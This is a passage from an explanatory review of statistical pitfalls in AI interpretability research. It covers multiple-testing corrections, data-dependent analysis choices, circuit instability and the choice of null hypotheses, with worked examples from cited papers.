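2. Create a synthetic "knockoff" of each feature, with the same pattern of correlations with the other features, without looking at the sentiment labels.
3. Train a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
4. Score each feature by the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
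5. Select the features that score above a threshold.

A feature that adds nothing should be as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many large positive scores are flukes. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ target FDR

With a target of 10%, Enkhbayar selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. This implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158.

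The guarantee depends on the knockoffs being realistic copies, which requires knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated the distribution with a multivariate bell curve. SAE activations are usually zero, with occasional large values, so the fit is probably poor and the true FDR could differ from 10%. The paper also uses a single random seed, and a different seed could change which features are selected.

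The method does not support some of the paper's conclusions. Enkhbayar infers that 75% of the 512 features carry no signal about sentiment, but a feature that does carry a signal can miss the threshold because the test lacked the power to detect it, or because another feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar also treats features with strongly negative scores as actively misleading, but under this method, features that add nothing are expected to have negative scores.

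It also cites a 5.4-fold "signal-to-noise ratio" between the scores of selected and rejected features as evidence that the selected ones are genuine. This is double dipping, because the same scores determined the selection. Selecting the top quarter of values from normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2, within the 2 to 3 range that the paper describes as meaningful. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was likewise measured on its training sentences. Calculating both figures on held-out data would have been fairer.

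### Testing with e-values

All these methods assume that the researcher fixes the amount of data in advance. In practice, people often check the results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied. If there is no effect and a researcher checks after each of ten equal batches, stopping as soon as p < 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

An e-value avoids this. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most one if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. Researchers can multiply the e-values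 from successive batches, just as a gambler can stake everything on the next bet. They can therefore check the result and stop at any time, which is why statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

The e-BH procedure adapts Benjamini-Hochberg, a method for testing many hypotheses at once, to e-values. With K hypotheses, it rejects the k with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K / (α × k). Unlike Benjamini-Hochberg, it controls the false discovery rate at level α however the tests are related.

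*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) used e-BH to test whether a network depends on particular SAE features, comparing its behaviour with and without each one. On a synthetic task with a known answer, the procedure made no false discoveries in 10 runs, against a target false discovery rate of 5%, which suggests that it was stricter than necessary.

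Khera then tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to the store, John gives a drink to someone, and the network has to supply the name "Mary". Six features passed, so under the basic rule each had an e-value of at least 89 / (0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fitted the task.

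Knockoffs selected none of the features on the same data. The two methods were testing different claims, so this isn't clear evidence that e-values are better. Knockoffs look for features that carry information about a label, while Khera was looking for features that affect the network. The threshold rule that Enkhbayar used also can't return a short list. Because of the "1 +" in its formula, it selects either no features or at least 20 at a target of 5%, and either none or at least 10 at a target of 10%. If Khera used the same rule, knockoffs could not have selected just six.

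Madras and colleagues ran a larger test, on patterns in models' outputs instead of their internal features. They had language models search the outputs of other models for patterns, such as a tendency to write summaries of more than 100 words. Without a correction, an average of about 40% to 95% of discoveries were false, depending on the method and task. The researchers then reserved half of the queries for testing the proposed patterns on new outputs and applied the e-BH correction with a target of 10%. This brought the average share of false discoveries to around the target, but also reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36%.

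Part of that loss comes from having to set a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. A researcher who allows for 200 and tests only 100 demands twice as much evidence as necessary. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee, DISCO gives the search only a rough measure of the evidence for each pattern and stops testing a pattern once the evidence reaches a preset level or the rounds run out.

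Anytime-valid methods can also measure the size of an effect. Asiaee uses them to produce confidence intervals that remain valid while a researcher monitors an intervention experiment or directs it towards suspected failures.

### What a corrected result certifies

FDR control limits the average share of false positives among the features a procedure selects, over many repetitions. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false positives, but the share in a particular list could be 20%. The guarantee also applies only to the full list, so if someone picks out the ten features with the most appealing labels, most of those might be false positives.

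Even a list with no false positives would usually establish only associations, as a single significant test does. Correcting for multiple tests does not show whether each feature's label is right.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) faced this problem in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* when they tested 24,576 features for an association with mistakes by GPT-2 small. They used 300 prompts from the same name-completion task, and the network got 79.7% of them right. They chose Holm's strict correction because they planned to read the label of every significant feature, and 146 features passed.

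The strongest feature was far more active when the network failed, with a Cohen's d of 2.93. Its label was "cryptographic keys", which an automated check had scored 96 out of 100. The feature was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which the object that changed hands was "the keys". The network failed on 42 of those prompts and on only 19 of the other 255. This pattern counts against Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first idea, that the concept of a cryptographic key was somehow interfering with the task.

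The association with failure was therefore real, and the correction had worked, but the explanation was still wrong. Removing the feature did not help the network, whose accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the researchers generated new sets of prompts with five random seeds, the network kept failing on "the keys", but this feature ranked first only once.

The effective sample was also smaller than 300, because the 300 prompts used only eight different objects and the failures depended heavily on which object appeared. Correcting for the number of features does not account for this clustering.

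A feature's rank on a list corrected for multiple testing is also an unreliable guide to its influence on the network. Guo and colleagues used Benjamini-Hochberg to select 39 features for a task that included the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

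A label needs its own null hypothesis. To test the label "cryptographic keys", a researcher could collect passages about encryption that never use the word "key", along with passages about door keys and car keys. The test is whether the feature is more active on the encryption passages. If the feature mainly responds to the word "key", it will be more active on the passages about door keys and car keys.

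## Analysis choices that depend on the data

Correcting for multiple tests requires knowing how many tests there were. Even when a researcher ran only one, the p-value can be invalid if different data would have led them to run a different test.

### The garden of forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, a paper named after a story by Borges, distinguish four ways to test a hypothesis:

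1. Run the only test available.
2. Choose one test from several before seeing the data.
3. Look at the data and run one test, when other data would have suggested a different one.
4. Run many tests and report the best.

An ordinary p-value is valid for the first two. Gelman and Loken think that many researchers do the third, believe they are doing the second, and take any criticism as an accusation of the fourth.

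A p-value is a statement about datasets the researcher could have seen but didn't, so calculating it requires knowing how the researcher would have analysed them. It can therefore be fair to criticise a study for what the researcher would have done with different data.

In Gelman and Loken's example, a researcher predicts that Democrats will do better on a maths test framed around health care, and Republicans on one framed around the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one test, and that test seems to follow from the theory.

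Suppose an interpretability researcher could measure an effect at the last token of a sentence or averaged over all tokens, and that the two measurements are independent. The researcher plots both, sees that the last token looks more promising and tests only that one. If there is no effect, the chance of a significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had tested both and reported the better result.

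A data-dependent choice does more damage the more closely it is tied to the result. In an example from Rubin, a researcher expects men to have higher self-esteem than women, finds that the scores are skewed, and takes their logarithms before testing. This is also a forking path, but probably a mild one, because the skewness of the whole sample reveals little about the gap between men and women.

### Deliberate searching and open searching

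P-hacking usually means trying several analyses and reporting one that reached significance. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect and measured how often four such practices produced a false positive, against a nominal rate of 5%. Each used alone, choosing among two correlated outcomes and their average gave a rate of 9.5%, adding participants when the first result was not significant gave 7.7%, optionally adjusting for gender gave 11.7%, and optionally dropping one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. Using all four together raised the rate to 60.7%.

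They also ran a real experiment in which students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song (p = 0.04). In the short report, they mentioned 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the age of each student's father. In the full report, they disclosed 34 students, a third song, many other measurements, and a check for significance after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for the father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

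Simmons and colleagues attribute this behaviour to ambiguity about the right analysis and a desire for a significant result, not to malice. Gelman and Loken regret the spread of the term "p-hacking" because researchers who know they did not try many analyses conclude the problem can't apply to them.

A researcher who tests 1,000 features and reports that number can use a standard correction, but when analysis choices depend on the data (forking paths), nobody knows how many tests to correct for. Simmons and colleagues rejected stricter significance thresholds as a remedy for this reason, and added that choosing a correction would give researchers even more flexibility.

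### Forks in an interpretability study

Most interpretability studies involve several choices like these, and each option has a respectable justification.

| Choice | Some options | A justification that would sound natural afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Early, middle or late | Abstract concepts form in the middle layers |
| Token pooling | Last token, average or maximum | The last token can draw on the whole sentence |
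| Activation threshold | Any activity, or only the strongest 1% | Weak activations are mostly noise |
| Prompt filter | All prompts, or only those answered correctly | The aim is to explain how the network succeeds |
| Ablation type | Replace an activation with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt | Zero may be a value the network never produces |
| Metric | Accuracy, or the change in the correct answer's probability | Accuracy misses small changes |
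| Circuit size | 10 connections, or 1,000 | A smaller circuit is easier to understand |

Take a study with four layer bands, three poolings, two filters and two metrics. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 paths. If no path has a real effect and the 48 results are independent, the chance that at least one has p < 0.05 is

1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.91

The 91% false-positive rate applies to a researcher who always ends up with a significant result when some analysis would give one. A researcher whose choices depend only loosely on the results would have a rate between 5% and 91%.

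In practice the paths share most of their data, so their results are correlated and the rate is lower. If the 48 test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one significant result is about 0.61. It falls to about 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9, and to 0.05 if all the paths give identical results. As with related features, the expected number of significant results stays the same (48 × 0.05 = 2.4), but they tend to occur together, so more datasets have none.

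### Keeping only the prompts the network gets right

The prompt filter changes the meaning of a score even if the researcher chose it in advance. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), for example, looks for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17__". It uses 500 prompts to find the circuit and 500 to evaluate it, and considers only prompts on which the network gave a valid answer. This is a sensible way to study how the network succeeds, but the score doesn't measure how well the circuit explains the network's failures.

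In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored circuits separately on the prompts the full network got right and those it got wrong. On the task of naming who received an object, four circuits for GPT-2 small chose the same name as the network on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the network got right. On the prompts it got wrong, the circuits matched it only 11.4% to 41.7% of the time, because they usually gave the right answer even then.

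Dropping the filter would not have revealed this, because errors are rare on this task. The network made 225 errors in one test set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of them could still match the network on over 99% of prompts. The filter matters more on hard tasks. On a set of science questions, a small circuit reproduced 80.3% of the Gemma model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Gemma was wrong on 38% of the questions used to find the circuit. At that error rate, the circuit would score 80% with the filter and about 70% without it.

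Part of the gap arises because errors are often narrow decisions, which any small disturbance can change. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally narrow, several gaps on the science questions shrank, and one reversed. The gaps on the name task remained. Restoring some attention heads that the published circuit had left out raised its match on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its match on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that the original circuit lacked parts that the network uses.

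Keeping only the questions a model answers correctly can also create patterns in the data. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses this filter in tests of whether a model relies on the reasoning it writes out before answering. Suppose a model relies on its reasoning for half of 1,000 questions, has a shortcut to the answer for half, and the two are unrelated. If either is enough to get the answer right, the model fails only on the 250 questions with neither. It relies on its reasoning in 500 of the 750 correct answers, so the share rises from 50% to 67%. The filter also makes reasoning and shortcuts look like substitutes, because the model uses its reasoning for every correct answer without a shortcut but for only half of those with one. The remaining questions also tend to be easier, which adds a further bias.

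### One network analysed thousands of ways

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much an explanation can vary when the network and the task stay the same. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk systems reach decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same software would give the same explanation.

The network was GPT-2 small and the task was again to name the recipient of an object. Mahale preregistered the study, recording the analysis plan before running it, and took every option from a published implementation. There were seven discovery objectives (the quantities used to judge which connections matter), seven types of ablation, four metrics, three rules for setting the circuit's size, two prompt formats and five random samples of prompts. Five of the ablations also needed altered prompts, which came in four versions,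 so there were 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and altered prompt. The total was

7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 analyses

One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the rule for setting its size. The remaining 7,561 produced an explanation.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale defined the flip rate as the chance that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements. Under the plan, the explanations counted as unstable only if the whole confidence interval for the flip rate was above 20%.

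The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common conclusion, reached in 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from early layers in a distributed circuit. The next, reached in 28%, was that it came from late layers in a sparse circuit. Much of the disagreement was about circuit size, so Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The layer band identified as the source of the behaviour still differed in 27.1% of pairs (95% confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%).

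Mahale also built random circuits of the same sizes, and the comparison with them changed direction once size was fixed:

| Flip rate | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer band and size class, all circuits | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Layer band and size class, equal numbers of connections | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Layer band only, equal numbers of connections | 27.1% | 38.2% |

The discovered circuits are more stable on average than random circuits of the same size, although those with 500 to 2,000 connections are less stable. The discovered circuits look less stable in the first row because it pools all sizes. Every random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 of the network's components and so produces the same statement, which lowers the overall disagreement rate for random circuits.

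The average flip rate of 27% for equal-sized pairs also combines very different cases, so it is not a good estimate for a circuit of any particular size. Just over half of these pairs have only 10 connections, and their statements differ 45% of the time. More than a third have 10,000 connections, about 31% of the network, and their statements never differ.

One possible objection is that the circuits look different but do the same computation. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed 60% of the time, but almost all of that was what their accuracies would produce by chance. (Cohen's kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement, was 0.015.)

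It is less clear whether all the analyses were equally defensible. Changing the ablation or metric partly changes the question being tested, and one of the four metrics accounted for 52% of the analyses that produced a circuit. But even if everyone used the same metric, the overall flip rate would be 59.4%. The study covers one small network and one task, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

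### Different samples and different settings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) kept the method fixed and varied the data. They used a bootstrap, which makes new datasets of the same size as the original by drawing prompts from it at random, with repeats allowed. For each combination of three models and three tasks, they made 100 such datasets and used each one to search for a circuit. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

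The average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have that overlap if they shared about 72 of them. Results ranged from 0.33 for one Llama model on the task about years to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on matching verbs to nouns, where every resample gave the same circuit.

Newly generated datasets gave more similar circuits than bootstrap samples did, with an average overlap of 0.79. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than its individual connections. But fresh samples should vary about as much as bootstrap samples of the same size, so the higher overlap may come from some other difference between the experiments.

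They then changed the settings while keeping the data the same. For a Llama model on the task about years, six of seven configurations produced circuits that fit about equally well, each disagreeing with the model on roughly 20% of prompts. Yet one of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. Rival circuits that fit equally well are a problem for intervention tests too. An overlap of 0.071 on the name task is less informative, because the circuits there disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts or more and so were poor explanations.

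Scores for single connections are already unstable. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of removing a connection typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The faster approximations that researchers use instead often varied by more than the average. Because these scores determine whether each connection is included in a circuit, small differences between them can change which connections are chosen.

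The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so it can be low even when a few connections recur in most circuits. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small, a few connections appeared in more than 80% of the 330 circuits. They suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

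The studies by Mahale and by Méloux and colleagues combined analysis options by computer, so they do not show how often real researchers would disagree. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) tested this in neuroscience. Seventy teams received the same fMRI scans of 108 people and the same nine hypotheses, each predicting activity in a particular brain region. Each team analysed the data as it normally would and reported whether the result for each hypothesis was significant.

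No two teams used the same procedure. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams found a significant result, and for three others only 6% did. For the remaining five, the figure was between 21% and 37%. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. At least four teams found support for each hypothesis, so a researcher determined to confirm any of the nine could have done so with a procedure that one of the teams used.

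The teams' brain maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did. Teams with very similar maps sometimes gave opposite answers, because small differences near the threshold can change the answer. Combining the maps produced a significant consensus on active regions for eight of the nine hypotheses.

Some of the disagreement also came from mistakes. For two of the hypotheses, several teams' maps ran opposite to most of the others, and at least four of these teams had failed to separate the response to potential gains from general activity during the task. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) argues that avoidable pitfalls contributed to the variability in studies of this kind. If so, better statistical practice would remove some of that variability, but teams that made no errors would still face real choices about how to analyze the data.

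### Preregistration, multiverses and severity

Preregistration fixes the analysis before the data can influence it. Gelman and Loken describe a study by Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a large new sample and a predetermined analysis. If the first estimate had been right, the second study would have had over a 99% chance of detecting the effect, but its p-value was 0.59.

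But a preregistered analysis is still only one of the possible analyses, and another team might have registered a different one. It can also make the wrong comparison. The plan for *Explanation Multiplicity* was to compare discovered and random circuits of all sizes together, which would have been misleading without the breakdown by size. Gelman and Loken add that preregistration means little when researchers already know the data well, as political scientists know past elections. The same is largely true of GPT-2 small and the name task, which interpretability researchers have studied for years.

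Another remedy is a multiverse analysis, which reports the results of every defensible analysis. Mahale proposes that anyone who files an explanation should list the reasonable options, run all of them and report the share that support the most common statement. For the name task, that share was 41%, far below the 80% that the plan's most lenient standard requires. Simmons and colleagues recommend a smaller step, which is to report the result with any excluded observations put back. For a circuit, that would mean giving the score on all prompts beside the score on prompts the model answers correctly.

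It is difficult to decide which procedures to include in a multiverse analysis. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that such an analysis assumes every procedure in it is correct. If half the procedures share a flaw, their agreement is not evidence that the result is true, and a minority of sound procedures will look like an anomaly. Researchers could also choose procedures that give the answer they want, unless they fix the list in advance.

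In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a more general standard, the severity requirement, which holds that a claim lacks support if little or nothing has been done to find its flaws. She applies it to "explanation hacking", in which the owner of a decision system searches through a person's characteristics until some correlate with the decision, then offers these as the reason. Such a search could produce a plausible reason even for a decision made at random, so finding one is no evidence that the reason is correct.

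The severity requirement allows some searching. Police who search a DNA database for a match already know that someone left the sample, and the matching procedure is reliable. Mayo contrasts this with a search that could mistake chance for a real effect. Searching a model's layer for the component responsible for an effect on the output is somewhat similar to the DNA search if the researcher has firmly established that the layer has that effect and the search method rarely picks the wrong component. The requirement gives no formula for how much testing is enough, and readers can't apply it if a paper omits the analyses that failed.

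Strict rules could also prevent discoveries. Gelman and Loken say that their own most important hypotheses came from looking at data, and that they could not have written them down beforehand. They have some sympathy for a researcher who replies that a different result would have led to a different paper, and that science should report what it finds. But that researcher cannot interpret the p-value in the usual way, because the 5% error rate no longer holds.

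Simmons and colleagues would accept free exploration if researchers either label the work as exploratory and disclose what they tried, or follow it with an exact repeat of the analysis that worked. Such a repeat takes little effort in interpretability, where a program can often generate hundreds of new prompts in seconds.

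## Choosing what counts as chance

A researcher who fixes the analysis in advance still has to decide what to compare the result with. Suppose a probe uses a network's activations to predict whether film reviews are positive, and gets 80% of 1,000 new reviews right. Random guessing would get about half of them right, and the p-value against guessing is below 10⁻⁷⁵. Now suppose the researcher also trains probes on many copies of the network with random weights, and these probes average 79% accuracy, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. About one random network in six would do at least as well as the trained one, so the p-value against random networks is about 0.16.

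Both p-values are correct. The first is strong evidence that the activations carry information about sentiment, but the second means there is little evidence that training put that information there.

### Six kinds of chance

Every null hypothesis keeps part of the experiment as it is and replaces another part with something random. Rejecting it gives evidence about the replaced part. The table compares six options for a language model. A model's embeddings are the learned vectors that initially represent each token, and its blocks are the layers that then process them.

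| Comparison | What it keeps | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Only the mix of labels | The activations carry some information about the label |
| Shuffled labels | The network, its activations and the whole fitting procedure | The activations and labels are more closely linked than the procedure could manage with noise |
| Random directions | The network and its activations | This direction does better than an arbitrary one |
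| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular neurons |
| Random blocks with trained embeddings | The architecture and the learned token vectors | The trained blocks do better than random processing of the same vectors |
| Fully random weights | The architecture and the input | Training made a difference somewhere |

Shuffled labels are especially useful after a search. If the researcher tried every layer and reported the best, repeating the whole search on each shuffled dataset shows how well the best layer would score by chance.

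Random directions are often a weak baseline because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A direction fitted to real data will usually pick up some of that variation, even if the data have nothing to do with the concept.

A random rotation mixes the neurons together but preserves the distances and angles between activations. A standard linear probe therefore scores the same on rotated activations as on the originals, so it can never beat this baseline. Rotations are better suited to testing claims about individual neurons, such as the claim that a particular neuron responds to sentiment.

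Random blocks with trained embeddings are usually harder to beat than fully random weights, because the embeddings may already contain much of the information the probe is meant to detect. But even if a probe beats any of the six nulls, the network may not use that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers always report which null they chose, and notes that several, including rotations and shuffled labels, take little compute even on large models.

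### Attribution maps on randomised networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of attribution maps, also called saliency maps. A map that explains a trained network should change when the network's weights are scrambled. In the first test, the researchers replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and measured how similar each new map was to the original. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

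The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The plain gradient shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM is a coarser map built from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. It discards negative values while tracing the gradient back to the image, which gives cleaner-looking pictures. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

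For some other methods, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity between maps. Integrated Gradients roughly multiplies the gradient by the image, so the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised many layers. The sizes of the scores also stayed similar, but their signs changed, so the correlation between signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that random weights affected the maps of every method that leaves the gradients unmodified.

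Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that two similar maps can both be right. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ, such as pairs of photographs where only one photograph determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for the random one.

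Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. A few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that a method ignores the network, but they do not show that the method is reliable. Yona and Greenfeld also suspect that the check is so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

A map can also pass because it is full of noise, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed. One common measure of similarity, SSIM, compares matching patches of two maps and includes the factor

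(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero too. The check treats low similarity as success, so a method that produced random specks would get an almost perfect score.

A partly randomised network also keeps some of its original behaviour. Strong activations from the layers that are still trained tend to remain influential. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size, the weaker group's total contribution will be larger under random weights only about 6% of the time. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in such a network, its outputs still correlated with the original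 outputs, so an accurate map should not have changed much.

They also ran a different test, blurring the regions that each map marked as most important and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation did better on this test than the gradient methods that had beaten it on the randomisation check. Blurring is also an imperfect test, because it creates images unlike those the network saw in training. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, another method that does badly on the randomisation check and well on the blurring test. The researchers still accept the principle behind the randomisation check, but they advise using it to find out whether a map responds to the network at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

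### Concept vectors and random concepts

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for asking whether a concept such as "striped" matters to a classifier's decisions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it with a significance test built in. For stripes and zebras, it works as follows:

1. Record a layer's activations for some images of stripes and some random images.
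2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept vector is the direction that points from the random images towards the striped ones, at right angles to the classifier's boundary.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether a small step along the concept vector would raise the network's score for "zebra".
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it would. This is the TCAV score.

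Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. They reported only the concepts that passed. The test removed some suspicious results, such as high scores for "dotted" on zebras in one layer.

This null has two problems. One is sample size again, because repeat runs take little compute. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the p-value would be about 0.59 after 30 runs and 0.03 after 500. The other is that every run uses the same concept images. If the "concept" were 50 arbitrary photographs, the vectors from all 500 runs would share whatever was peculiar to those photographs, and their scores could fall consistently on one side of 0.5.

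*Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses a later version of the test, which compares the concept's average score with the average for vectors trained to separate one random set from another. The random average is often very close to 0.5, so the two versions may not differ much in practice.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of null matters. They picked concepts that seemed irrelevant to a class, such as texture for great white sharks, and counted every significant result as a false positive. They tried three nulls with TCAV and with their own method, RCAV, which takes a larger step along the concept vector and measures the actual change in the output.

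| Null hypothesis | False positives, TCAV | False positives, RCAV |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Shuffled concept labels | 60% | 13% |

All six percentages match counts out of 15, so they probably come from three textures at five layers, which is a small sample. The comparison also assumes that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks. If that were true and the test were valid, about 5% of results should be significant, but TCAV's rate was 60% even with shuffled labels. One possible reason is that a vector for any coherent visual property affects most classes at least slightly, while a vector trained on shuffled labels represents no property. Beating shuffled labels would then show only that the vector captures something real about images, not that the concept matters to the class.

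The t-test's failure does not mean that TCAV scores are wrong. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures with captions, some of which were wrong, and then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which ones had relied on the text. The TCAV scores closely matched the test results. When 50 people looked at attribution maps for two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. TCAV did less well on single images. Pfau and colleagues slightly changed the contrast of tissue images and found no detectable relationship between TCAV's sensitivities and the change in the network's output. However, Kim and colleagues had designed the score for whole classes.

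Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, analyse another weakness. TCAV counts only whether each sensitivity is positive or negative. If a concept has no influence, the estimated sensitivity is close to zero and its sign is a coin flip, however many images the researcher uses. They replace each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1. In their preferred version, this is

Φ(S / standard error of S)

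where S is the estimated sensitivity and Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below a given value. They interpret the result as the probability that the concept has a positive influence.

This makes the scores more stable, but it brings back the problem of sample size. The formula equals one minus the one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the sensitivity is zero. If the true sensitivity is zero, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but even a tiny positive sensitivity makes the result approach 1 as the number of images grows.

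### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random networks, and gives each result a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Both numbers include the trained network itself. If the null hypothesis is true, the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the others, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 101 scores. The probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less is then at most 5%. This is a Monte Carlo test, which uses random simulations instead of a formula for the null distribution.

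According to the paper, no dead-salmon results can remain if the null networks have fully random weights. This claim is slightly too strong, because a test at the 5% level will still find a significant result in up to one random network in 20.

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for, and Z is the number of standard deviations between a score and the average comparison score.

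| Task | Null networks | Result against a simple baseline | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Fully random weights | Every layer is better, by a large margin | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Fully random weights | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better, with much smaller effects |
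| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia-160M | Random blocks with trained embeddings | The embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45 (Z ≈ 100) | The final layers are better (Z ≈ 25) |

For the place names, random blocks made the information harder to read, with R² falling from about 0.45 at the embeddings to about 0.38 after the last block.

The sentiment result is the most surprising. If the threshold was 0.05, then at every layer at least five of the 100 random networks must have matched or beaten the trained one. Random networks can do this because they still give different words different vectors. A probe can learn which vectors are common in positive reviews, even though the network has never learned what any word means.

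One could object that this makes the test unfair. The word "the" is always the same part of speech, and that information is just as real after it has passed through random layers, so a layer that fails the test may still contain plenty of information about grammar. The researchers agree, but reply that comparing a probe with guessing does not separate what the network computed from what was already in its input, and that the test should measure how much the trained network adds. They suggest that a useful contrast would be a task whose answer a linear probe cannot read directly from the tokens.

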